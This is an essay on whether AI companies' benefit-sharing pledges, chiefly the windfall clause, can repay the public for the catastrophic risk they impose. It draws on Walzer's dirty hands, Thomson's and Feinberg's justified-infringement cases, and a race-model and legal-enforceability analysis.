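# Benefit-sharing and compensation pledges as repayment for imposing AI risk

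## Background: racing, imposed risk and moral remainder

Benefit-sharing means giving the public part of the gains from a technology, for any reason. In artificial intelligence it has mostly taken the form of promises by companies or their founders to give away some of their profits or stock if the business succeeds. The main ones are the windfall clause, a proposed commitment by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large future profits; the 2019 cap on investors' returns at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the shares its foundation holds; and the public benefit fund and founders' pledges at Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

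One defence of benefit-sharing and compensation pledges is that they divide good fortune fairly. Another is that the builders owe the public for putting it at risk, and the pledges are an attempt to repay that debt. Some leaders of AI companies say that their technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that AI kills a large part of humanity, causes its extinction or permanently disempowers it, yet they continue to build it.

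### The racing argument

The leaders' reason for building something that they think dangerous has a simple form.

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever any single company decides.
2. Powerful AI from a careless or ill-intentioned builder is more dangerous than powerful AI from a careful one.
3. So a careful builder makes the world safer by building, and by staying near the front, than by standing aside.

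The conclusion also needs two assumptions that are seldom stated explicitly. The firm that reasons this way must actually be the careful one, and its entry must not speed up the others enough to cancel the gain.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument several times in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that forgoing the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that rushing it would be reckless. Anthropic looked for a middle way, building carefully while succeeding commercially, in the hope that AI firms would start to compete on safety. Amodei stated the first premise more plainly in a January essay, which called the coming period a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) stated the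 second premise, that in a world where many actors can build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously", because the chance that someone misuses a model, or that its makers lose control of it, depends on how they train it, test it and hold it back.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown but did not retract the argument. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The reception of his proposal gave the argument's first premise some support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal. But President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called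 the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. One company stopping work would not change either government's mind.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, rejects the premise that AI will come anyway. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", he wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He notes that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and he blames the present race on a handful of companies that no one restrains. He adds that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The premise is probably the weakest part of the argument, because each competitor cites the others as proof of it while helping to make it true. Still, both men could be right, since it may be that no single firm can stop the race but governments could. The question of whether the builders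 owe a repayment for a justified act arises only if one grants the argument, at least provisionally. If the argument fails, the complaint against them is much simpler, because they are doing an ordinary wrong.

### A risk that nobody agreed to bear

Imposing a risk means exposing people to a chance of harm that they did not agree to bear. A patient can accept or refuse the risks of an operation, but no one can opt out of a catastrophic risk from AI. It falls even on people who have never used a chatbot and people whose countries have no AI industry.

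A careful builder can make everyone safer and still impose risk. In an invented example, rivals' systems carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if the careful firm stays out. If it enters and takes the lead, the total falls to 7 per cent, of which 2 points come from the firm's own systems. Everyone's risk falls by 3 points, which is a serious defence of building, but the firm still imposes the 2 points. If its own model causes the catastrophe, the dead may well include people who would have survived had it stayed out, and the lower overall risk would be an odd justification for their deaths.

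When a sober passenger takes the wheel from a drunk driver, pedestrians are safer, and few people would say that she owes them anything for the small remaining chance of an accident. An AI company's position is less favorable, because it earns money from developing AI and intends to continue, whereas she has no stake in the journey and would presumably pull over if she could.

Amodei's own view of the odds gives the company a larger part in the risk. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does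 their job. But if Amodei is right that builders can change the odds, they have partly chosen them. In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, Amodei also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. On his account, some of the present danger therefore comes from the pace of development, which the companies set for everyone else as well as for themselves.

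### Dirty hands

Philosophers speak of dirty hands when a leader does a real wrong because the alternative is worse. The phrase comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader says that his hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. The American political theorist Michael Walzer made it a philosophical problem in *Political Action* (1973). He argued that an act of government may be exactly right when judged by its consequences and yet leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

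Walzer's best-known example is a politician who has just won office on a promise to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the colonial capital, timed to go off within twenty-four hours, and his side has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong and said so throughout his campaign, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings. Walzer does not think the politician should have refused, but he does think the politician is guilty of a moral crime.

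The politician's guilt is more than sadness, because he has broken a rule that still stands, and Walzer expects him to know it. Augustine described a soldier who grieves over the killing he does in a just war, but did not think the soldier had done wrong. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences will say the politician has no reason for guilt, or perhaps that guilt is useful because it stops people from breaking rules lightly. Walzer answers the second suggestion by arguing that the more fully a man accepts this account of his guilt, the less likely he is to feel it.

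Walzer tests the point with the example of a firing squad. Commanders sometimes load a few of the rifles with blanks so that no member of the squad knows whether he fired a fatal shot. This is a kindness to men who think the execution is rightful. But if a man believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, Walzer says his belief was not morally serious. A pledge could similarly ease a founder's mind without changing whatever he has to answer for.

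Walzer also denies that a good outcome removes the guilt. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had suggested that a leader in this position is justified if the good he hoped for arrives. Walzer allows that the victims might absolve him once they see the result, but holds that "history has no powers of absolution". For AI, this would mean that a rich and healthy future does not by itself excuse the people who gambled with others' lives to reach it.

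Walzer's reasons for setting politicians apart from "other entrepreneurs" apply only partly to AI executives. He says politicians claim to act for the public while serving themselves, rule over it, and use violence against it. An AI executive commands no police, but the first reason fits well enough, since people who make the racing argument claim to act on everyone's behalf and will become rich if they succeed. Walzer's remark that politicians take chances "that put us, or some of us, in danger" also fits. He grants in passing that the problem of dirty hands arises outside politics too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, his later work narrowed the problem to emergencies that threaten a whole community's survival, which is roughly the scale of the dangers cited in the racing argument.

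Two details count against the executive. First, some theorists hold that democratic citizens share responsibility for their leaders' dirty hands because they authorised them to govern. The public does not elect the head of an AI company, so it does not share his responsibility in this way. Second, Walzer's leaders chose their posts, and he thinks that people probably have a right to avoid positions that might force them to do terrible things. Amodei writes that "whether to work in the field at all" was a haunting question for him, and he could have decided not to. According to the encyclopedia entry, anyone who pleads necessity must also try to change the circumstances that created it, or the plea is unconvincing. A company that relies on the racing argument would therefore have to work to end the race, whatever it pays.

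Walzer then asks how a leader with dirty hands answers for what he has done, and he describes three views from the literature. In Machiavelli's, success is enough. The prince does bad things well, wins glory, and leaves no record of how they affected him. The sociologist Max Weber described a tragic hero who knowingly gives up his soul for politics and suffers for it forever. Walzer suspects this hero of masochism or hypocrisy, and sometimes both, since nobody else can check the suffering: "he himself fixes the price he pays".

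The third picture comes from *The Just Assassins*, Albert Camus's play about terrorists in tsarist Russia who kill and are ready to die for it. Their execution completes the act and washes their hands clean. Walzer finds this picture extreme but still the most attractive of the three, because imagining a penalty that fits the crime makes people look closely at the crime. In its less extreme form, the doctrine is that a leader commits a determinate wrong and must bear a determinate penalty, after which his hands are clean again, or as clean as human hands can be.

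It is hard to find anyone to enforce repayment. A court can punish a protester who breaks the law for reasons of conscience, but when leaders break moral rules for reasons of state, "no one provides the punishment". A company's pledge falls between the positions of Camus and Weber. It can specify a definite sum, as a penalty would, but the company chooses the sum, the date and the recipient.

### Moral remainder and agent-regret

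A moral remainder is what a person still has to answer for after doing something wrong in itself but justified overall. The idea owes a great deal to the British philosopher Bernard Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), much modern moral theory holds that obligations cannot really conflict. On this view, if a person seems to have two obligations and cannot meet both, one of them did not actually apply. Williams thought this misrepresents moral thinking. He held that the overridden obligation did apply, and that the regret people feel afterwards is part of the evidence.

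One of Williams's cases is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to war. Fives (2024) describes how Williams responded to modern commentators who object to the play. Agamemnon will do something wrong and regret it whichever choice he makes, and the commentators object that no such conflict can arise. The encyclopedia gives a simpler case, which is not Williams's own. An officer from a wrecked ship uses an oar to beat drowning people away from a dangerously overcrowded lifeboat, and this saves as many people as possible. A strict defender of the theory that Williams attacked would have to tell the officer not to give it a second thought, since he did what morality required, but that cannot be the right thing to say to him.

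Williams also named a related feeling, agent-regret, which is regret at having done something oneself, beyond regret that it happened. His example is a driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. A bystander may grieve just as deeply, but only the driver has killed someone, and a friend who just told him it was not his fault would be missing something. On the separate question of what the driver should do next, *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* suggests guidance from tort law, under which people answer in court for harm to others, and restorative justice, in which those who did harm and those they harmed work out a repair together.

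Agent-regret and moral remainder differ in a way that matters for AI. The driver neglected no obligation, whereas Agamemnon, the officer and Walzer's politician knowingly harmed particular people. An AI builder who publishes essays about the danger is like them in foreseeing possible harm. He differs from all of them, including the driver, because the harm has not happened and may never happen. If he has something to answer for today, it is exposing people to the risk. How much he has to answer for could still depend on later luck. Williams observed that of two equally reckless motorists, people blame the one who hits a pedestrian more, and he did not regard this as a simple mistake, but it does not follow that the other motorist did nothing wrong.

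Even sincere regret does not compensate anyone. In a footnote, Walzer cites the American philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may be left with a "duty to make reparations", which Walzer thinks is closely connected to guilt. Unlike a feeling, a duty is something a person can discharge, by doing everything he owes so that nothing remains to answer for. Some philosophers, including Kai Nielsen, deny that a justified act leaves any guilt behind, and others treat dirty hands as a problem for politicians, which would exclude executives. The question about the pledges is therefore whether they can discharge what AI builders owe the people they put at risk, if the builders owe them anything.

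## When a justified act still leaves something to pay

A person can be right to do something and still owe money for doing it. If the racing argument succeeds, it shows that a careful firm may build dangerous AI, but not whether the firm owes compensation for the risk it imposes. Philosophers and judges have mostly considered this kind of question in cases with much smaller losses, such as a broken window or a damaged dock.

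### The hiker in the cabin

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977) gave the standard example. A hiker in the high mountains is caught in an unexpected blizzard that puts her life in danger. She finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter. She smashes a window, climbs in and waits three days for the storm to pass, eating the owner's food and burning his wooden furniture to keep warm.

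Feinberg thinks the hiker is plainly justified but has still infringed the owner's rights. Afterwards it would be natural for her to thank him and say she regrets the damage. More importantly, almost everyone would agree that she owes him for the food, the window and the furniture, for the same reason that a borrower must return what she borrowed. Feinberg distinguishes this debt from any sympathy or charity she might also offer.

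*Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), a blog post by Natural Rights Libertarian, changes the story by putting the owner at home. The hiker begs to come in, and he tells her to go away because the cabin is private property. She may force her way in, but she must still pay for what she uses because the loss falls on him. He owes her an apology because he was wrong to refuse her.

### The ship at the dock

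The same pattern appears in law, in the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). On 27 November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm blew up. By the time the crew finished, at about ten at night, the wind had reached 50 miles per hour and was still rising. They signalled for a tug, but none could come out. They kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced lines that parted or chafed, sometimes with thicker ones, while the wind and waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, according to a teaching summary, *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, and the jury gave them $500.

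The court found no fault in the crew. They had moored at a proper place, the storm was worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, and letting the ship drift would have been highly imprudent. The shipping company argued that it therefore owed nothing. The majority disagreed because the crew had deliberately held the ship at the dock, and so had "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". The dock's owners would have had to bear the loss themselves if the ship had broken down and the storm had thrown her against the dock, or if the lines had parted without negligence. The court compared the company to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but must pay for it when he can. It added that if the crew had taken a valuable cable lying on the dock, the cable's owner could have recovered its value, however necessary the taking was.

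Two judges dissented. Judge Lewis thought the damage was an inevitable accident, and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it accepts the risk of storms. He also found it odd that changing the ropes should make the company liable, when by the majority's own reasoning it would have owed nothing if the crew had used strong ropes from the start. This is a fair criticism of where the majority set the limit of liability, but the majority's main idea still holds, because a crew that fastens new ropes in a storm is choosing to let the ship batter the dock.

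Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, makes a more serious legal objection. Nothing in the record suggests that the crew's lives were in danger, so the case concerned property damaged to save other property, and the line about the starving man was an aside. Christie holds that the weight of legal authority is against making people pay for property they destroy to save a life, and that such a duty is morally doubtful too, so he would not make the hiker pay. He cites an 1877 English case in which a storm drove a ship against a dock after rescuers had taken off the crew, causing more than £2,800 in damage. The House of Lords held that the shipowner was not liable without fault. But nobody was holding that ship against the dock, so the Minnesota judges might well have decided the case the same way.

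Christie is probably right that lawyers have read too much into *Vincent*. His objection weakens Feinberg's argument less, because Feinberg's example rests on what people think the hiker owes, regardless of what a Minnesota court would make her pay. The exemption Christie wants would only partly cover an AI company, which claims to be protecting lives but, like the shipping company, is also protecting a valuable asset of its own.

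### Infringing and violating

The hiker seems to have acted against the owner's right without doing anything wrong. To describe this, Feinberg borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense and Rights* (1977). Someone infringes another person's right when she brings about something he had a right that she not bring about. She violates the right only if she also acts wrongly or unjustly in doing so. An infringement can therefore be justified.

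In Thomson's own example, a child will die unless he gets protein quickly, and the only source is a steak in the locked freezer of a rich neighbour, who is away for the weekend and can't be reached. Most people would say that a rescuer may break in. Thomson adds that the rescuer must later pay for the damage and replace the steak. She thinks this shows "conclusively" that the neighbour had a right that the rescuer crossed, because she sees no reason to compensate him if he had no such right.

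A justified infringement also differs from an excusable wrong. Thomson's later article *Some Ruminations on Rights* considers a similar case, where people break into a locked box to get a drug for a dying child. Someone who smashes the box in a rage that its owner provoked has acted wrongly, though the provocation may excuse him. The rescuers, by contrast, may act calmly after weighing everything, and a bystander could not truthfully tell them they ought not to go ahead.

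Thomson differs here from Walzer, whose politician does what he should and is still guilty. Thomson's rescuer did no wrong, so it is natural to think that he owes nothing more once he has paid. If an AI company wants to argue that money can fully make up for the risk it imposes, the rescuer is a better comparison than the politician.

### Whether the debt proves that a right was crossed

Some philosophers avoid the idea of a justified infringement by writing exceptions into the right. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, describes the view that the cabin owner's right does not include control of the cabin in certain emergencies, so the hiker infringes no right.

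Thomson replies that a clause forbidding only wrongful entry cannot explain why the hiker's entry was not wrong, because it presupposes the answer. If the clause instead lists the facts that make entry permissible, she argues, nobody can finish the list. A right not to be killed would need exceptions for villains, people who attack under a delusion, and a baby strapped to an attacker's tank, among others. Shafer-Landau reports a different objection from Phillip Montague, that if the hiker infringed no right, it is hard to explain why what she did to the owner matters morally at all.

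Defenders of exceptions can still ask whether a debt can arise only when someone has crossed a right. An insurer owes money after a fire that it did not start, and a taxpayer owes money without having harmed anyone. So the owner might have a right to payment after an emergency without having a right that the hiker stay out. Montague opened a debate about rights and duties of compensation in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 1984, and Peter Westen's comment and Davis's *Rights, permission, and compensation* followed in 1985.

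Thomson's later work gives this objection some support. In the article about the drug box, she says that the rescuers must pay some of the cost, but perhaps not all, because the burden of saving the child should be shared fairly. Suppose that two rescuers cause the owner a loss of $300. Three people are sharing the burden, so each should bear $100, and the rescuers owe the owner $200. For this reason she prefers not to call the payment compensation. She also imagines a state of eleven people, one of whom will die without a drug. Two others have plenty of it and refuse to give any, and Thomson thinks it unfair to leave the whole burden to the eight who have little. The two have not broken into anything, yet they owe a share. If fairness alone can create a debt, a debt is weaker evidence that a right was crossed than she first claimed.

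Fairness does not easily explain why the hiker owes this owner in particular, or why she should pay the whole sum when anyone else could help to cover it. The political philosopher Loren Lomasky, as summarised in Chapman's *Introduction*, offers an explanation based on rights. On this account, people are "project pursuers" with lives of their own to lead, and even a justified invasion of someone's rights leaves an imbalance between the two people that only compensation can correct. The objection therefore seems to show that money can be owed on several grounds, and that we can't tell from the debt alone which one applies. The best explanation of the cabin owner's complaint is still that somebody broke into his cabin.

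*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* goes further and rejects the thesis that someone who infringes a right must compensate its holder. One of its two arguments is that the thesis conflicts with a plausible form of luck egalitarianism, which roughly holds that people should not end up worse off than others through bad luck. In the cabin case, the hiker did not choose the blizzard any more than the owner did, so it is not obvious why she should bear the whole loss. The argument is weaker for a company that chose to enter a dangerous business and expects to profit from it.

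### Six conditions under which payment settles the matter

Most people would say that the hiker owes nothing more after paying for the furniture. No philosopher or court explains why in one place, but comparing the cases suggests six conditions for this.

1. The payer took the benefit. The hiker stayed warm, and the shipping company kept its ship. Thomson thinks that someone who kills an innocent person to save his own life owes compensation, but that the driver of a runaway trolley does not owe it if he turns onto a side track and kills one person to save five. Benefit may not be necessary for every debt, since she also charges the rescuer who gives the steak to a child. It does remove the payer's best reason for asking others to share the cost.

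2. The owner exists and can receive the payment. Feinberg discusses an attacker who drives a tank with a child tied to the front. The victim may blow up the tank to save his own life, and in doing so he infringes the child's right. She is dead, however, and Feinberg can say only that the victim must "set things straight somehow with her parents".

3. The loss can be replaced. Carpenters can repair a dock, and a shop sells chairs and tinned food. No sum would replace the last photograph of someone's dead mother, which is one of Thomson's examples of a thing that rescuers might need to destroy.

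4. The sum tracks the loss. The Minnesota court made the company pay to the extent of the injury. It did not ask how much the ship was worth or how profitable the company was.

5. The owner has a claim and is not waiting for a favour. The dock's owners could take the company to court. Thomson allows that the owner of the drug may turn the money down, but the rescuers must at least offer it, so the decision to let them off belongs to him.

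6. The payer admits the taking. If the hiker posted an unsigned envelope of cash, the owner would not know who had been in his cabin or whether the money was meant to cover everything.

The shipping company met the last condition only in part. It did not hide that its crew had kept the ship at the dock, but it denied owing anything until the court ruled against it. The $500 still settled the legal debt, because the dock's owners could enforce their claim. When nobody can enforce a claim, the payer's admission matters much more, because it may be the only evidence that the payment is for a debt.

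The third condition may also affect whether the act was permissible. Suppose the owner answers the telephone and refuses to give up his drug. Thomson thinks that the rescuers may take it anyway if it has little value to him, but not if it has immense value to him, even though the child will die. She prefers the explanation that a right is stronger the more its holder values what it protects. But she also describes another, in which the owner has a second and stronger right that nobody take the drug without compensating him for at least some of his loss. Rescuers who could never make up a meaningful part of the loss would cross that right as well. On this account, being unable to compensate the owner is a reason against acting, although Thomson thinks that even the stronger right could give way to something important enough. Robert Nozick's theory of when compensation can make it permissible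 to cross a person's boundaries starts from a similar concern.

The cabin, dock and freezer cases establish that a justified act can leave a debt, but in each of them the person who bears the loss loses only property. The argument is harder to extend to lives. Christie retells a case from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman in which Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin and takes some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, after making sure that he has left enough for her daily dose. Had he left her short, he would have put her life at risk to save his own, and a promise to pay her later would have been a poor answer. Thomson likewise says that the rescuers could not kill the owner of the drug to save the child.

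### Gift, price, compensation and reparation

The hiker might give the owner money, or something worth money, for different reasons, and the amount alone does not show which.

Suppose she sends him a case of wine the following Christmas. The wine is a gift because she would not have wronged him by not sending it. She still owes him for the furniture. He can complain if she replaces an oak table with a plastic one, but not about the quality of the wine.

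A payment is a price only if the owner agrees to it. If the hiker telephones before her trip and the owner lets her have the cabin for $100 a night, she has paid a price, because he could have refused and kept the cabin to himself. If she instead pushes banknotes under the door and then smashes the window, she has not paid a price, because he never accepted the offer. A price need not match the owner's loss, since he may charge more than the wear on his furniture or let a friend stay for a dollar. A fee that a government charges for a permitted act is a kind of price, while a fine is a punishment for a forbidden act.

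In Feinberg's story, the hiker later pays for what she ate, broke and burned. This is compensation because the payment is meant to leave the owner no worse off than if she had never come. This would be true even if he had not agreed and she did not think she had done anything wrong.

The hiker makes reparation if she pays the cabin's owner, apologises and accepts that she wronged him. Admitting the wrong is essential. Saying that she is sorry about the mess is not enough, because people can regret damage that they were right to cause. Philosophers disagree about what else amends require. On Thomson's account, the hiker in the original story has no wrong to admit, and an apology would be good manners at most. She would owe one if she had read the forecast, set out anyway and relied on finding somebody's cabin. Her entry would still be justified once the blizzard struck, but she would share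 the blame for the emergency.

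## The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reach a substantial fraction of the whole world's output, roughly 1 per cent. The researchers found no firm in history that had earned so much. A company would sign before anyone knows what it will earn or what damage it will do, whereas the hiker settles her debt after the storm, when she and the owner can count what she broke and burned. The paper was written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and OpenAI was one of the project's funders.

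The firm has to sign early, while a windfall is only a remote possibility and giving away a share of it costs little. A firm that already expects the money has far more to lose, so O'Keefe and colleagues thought the project was urgent.

Proponents of the windfall clause gave four public reasons for it. AI may put many people out of work. Its profits may go mostly to the shareholders of a few firms, who would also gain political power. Payments to everyone could keep societies stable while the economy changes. A costly promise would also strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone, at a time when critics were dismissing companies' ethical principles as "ethics washing".

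Repayment for imposed risk is not on this list, although the 2020 report comes close to it twice. In discussing whether the clause would discourage innovation, the report argues that it would make firms carry some of the public harms they cause and "compensate their bearers". The conclusion also repeats a remark from a conference paper with the same title, in which O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) objected to a few firms keeping the windfall partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk of innovations along the way". This is nearly an argument that the public has a claim on the proceeds. But the report also recommends the clause to companies as "supererogatory", meaning beyond what duty requires, which makes the donation more like the hiker's case of wine than her payment for the furniture. The donation would also arrive only if AI went well enough for someone to earn a windfall.

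### The brackets

A formula sets how much each signatory owes, and O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it to meet six requirements. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a firm has paid (transparency). The sum should depend on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks enormous today may look ordinary after decades of growth (scale-sensitivity), and it should be large enough to help with the problems that motivate the clause (adequacy). Firms should owe small amounts well before they earn a windfall (pre-windfall commitment). These early payments let everyone practise, and a firm that has paid for years will struggle to convince a court that it never meant to be bound. A firm should always be better off earning more (incentive alignment), and signing should leave it able to compete with firms that have not signed (competitiveness).

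Their illustrative formula works like an income tax. Each year the firm compares its pre-tax profit, including that of its subsidiaries, with gross world product, the total output of the world economy. It then pays a different rate on each slice of that profit. In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect the world economy to produce $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
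|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5 trillion | $488.12 billion |

The firm gives away just under 10 per cent of its profit and keeps more than $4.5 trillion before tax. The 50 per cent rate has almost no practical effect, because it applies only to profits above a tenth of the world's output, and "The Windfall Clause" describes a firm earning that much as hard to imagine.

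When the report was written, almost no firm would have owed anything under the clause. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made profits equal to about 0.06 per cent of world output. The report contradicts itself about the state oil company Saudi Aramco. One passage places it in the 1 per cent bracket, but according to another, no firm earned enough to owe anything.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the 1 per cent rate would start at a profit of about $120 billion and the 20 per cent rate at about $1.2 trillion. A few technology companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earn more than $120 billion a year before tax, so they would owe something if they had signed, but not much. A firm with a profit of $200 billion would pay 1 per cent of the $80 billion above the threshold, which is $800 million, or 0.4 per cent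 of its profit. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, since neither has $120 billion in annual revenue. Nvidia might also owe nothing, because O'Keefe and colleagues define a firm as one that builds or uses AI capable of producing a windfall, or tries to do so, and this may not cover selling chips.

Anthropic, whose chief executive has openly made the racing argument, would therefore owe nothing under the clause today. The formula is based on what the payer earns, whereas the Minnesota court based its award on what the dock's owners had lost. A company could expose everyone to a serious risk for ten years, go bankrupt and owe nothing under the clause.

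O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated what the promise would cost a firm on the day it signs. They gave the firm a 1 per cent chance of reaching the $5 trillion outcome, assumed that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever, and discounted the future at 10 per cent a year. They arrived at about $649 million, some 60 per cent more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year. They discounted by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, which raises the cost to about $1.08 billion. Either figure is modest for a company with a chance of earning almost 2 per cent of the world's output.

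### Why a firm might sign

The clause is voluntary, so O'Keefe and colleagues also had to explain why a company would sign it. They expected it to please customers and attract researchers who care about social responsibility. One study they cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. The clause could also make governments less inclined to tax or seize a successful AI company. The company would get these benefits as soon as it signed and pay much later, if at all. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that signing might make executives feel virtuous enough to behave worse elsewhere, but concluded that the clause was still worth having.

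Firms would have a better reason to sign the clause if it made the AI race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each firm in the model has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The firm with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

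In the model, every firm values a disaster at 0 and winning without one at 1. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the firm's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, a firm does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader's lead is smaller than e, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

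Under the clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. In the model, a second number, d, measures how much a firm dislikes the causes that receive the money, from 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause lowers the enmity that drives the race from e to e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd). If the winner gives everything away, enmity falls to zero, so no firm gains anything by cutting corners to win, and every firm chooses full safety.

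Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm is bound by it alone. Each firm then compares a race in which all have signed with one in which none has. With two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, both will pledge the whole prize as long as d is no higher than about 0.4.

Firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. In the two-firm case, the model's formulas give a 23 per cent risk of disaster without the clause. With five firms and the other numbers unchanged, the risk is about 45 per cent, and the firms would pledge everything even if d were as high as 0.67. They would sign even though they liked the donations less than a rival's victory, because the unsafe race is worth so little to each firm that it loses less by giving up the prize than it gains from the reduced danger.

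The model also covers firms that choose a clause after they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise pick a safety level of 0.6, and d is 0.5. If it pledges 57 per cent of the prize, it will choose full safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.71. The authors conclude that firms which signed early would rarely want to withdraw after learning their position. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would have been fully safe anyway. It gains nothing from the clause and would rather keep the prize, and it is also the firm most certain to owe the money.

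The calculations assume that the race has one winner, that a disaster hurts every firm equally, and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. They also assume that the winner pays, and the authors recognise the possibility that it won't as the largest worry. The firm in the $5 trillion example gives about a tenth of its profit. In the two-firm case, with d at 0.4, a pledge of a tenth would cut the risk of disaster only from about 23 per cent to about 22. To change the race, a clause would need far higher rates than those in the table.

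A company that pledged most of its winnings on condition that its rivals did the same would be working to end the race, as a plea of necessity requires. A payment after the fact cannot help end the race. If the model is roughly right, the clause is more useful for reducing the risk than for compensating people for it.

### Who could enforce it

The firm would sign its contract with a distributor, the organisation that receives and spends the money, and the people at risk would not be parties. A farmer in Kenya could not sue a company in California for a missed payment unless the contract gave her that right. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting individuals challenge how the distributor manages the money, and they describe charities whose charters allow an outside party to sue the managers. Those measures protect the money once the firm has paid it. If the firm refused to pay, the public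 would depend on the distributor to enforce the contract.

"The Windfall Clause" argues that American courts would hold a firm to the promise. They do not usually enforce promises to make gifts, but they make an exception for pledges to charity. Some states, including California and New York, require that someone has acted on the pledge, and setting up a distributor would probably count. Shareholders might object that the directors had given away their money. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, generally defers to directors' business judgment, and the paper argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the firm made it. It compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but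 they would not have seemed excessive when Facebook granted them.

This defence only works if a windfall was improbable when the firm signed, but that improbability would also weaken the distributor's case if the firm broke the contract early. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of an unfinished series on the clause in common-law countries, describes the lack of adequate remedies as the clause's most serious problem in English law.

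The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. English courts count only losses that both parties could have expected as a likely enough result of a breach, and they ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation". If a firm has already earned its windfall and refuses to pay, the distributor can use the firm's accounts to show what it is owed. Damages are harder to prove if the firm breaks the contract before then, perhaps by selling its most promising system. The distributor must then persuade a judge that a company with ordinary profits was about to capture more than 1 per cent of the world's output, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. Without a damaged dock to value, as the Minnesota judges had, a sceptical judge might award almost nothing.

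Suppose a firm expects to owe $488 billion under a windfall clause, but thinks a distributor would have only a one-in-five chance of recovering the money if the firm broke the contract. Breaking it would cost the firm about $98 billion on average, plus legal fees. Unless the firm cares about its reputation or keeping its word, it will default, which lawyers call efficient breach.

Judges can also order a party to do what it promised, but they are reluctant to do so when money would be an adequate substitute. English courts will not make such an order if it would force the firm to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, or if the promise was a pure gift. A distributor would therefore need to give the firm something in return, such as publicity for its donations.

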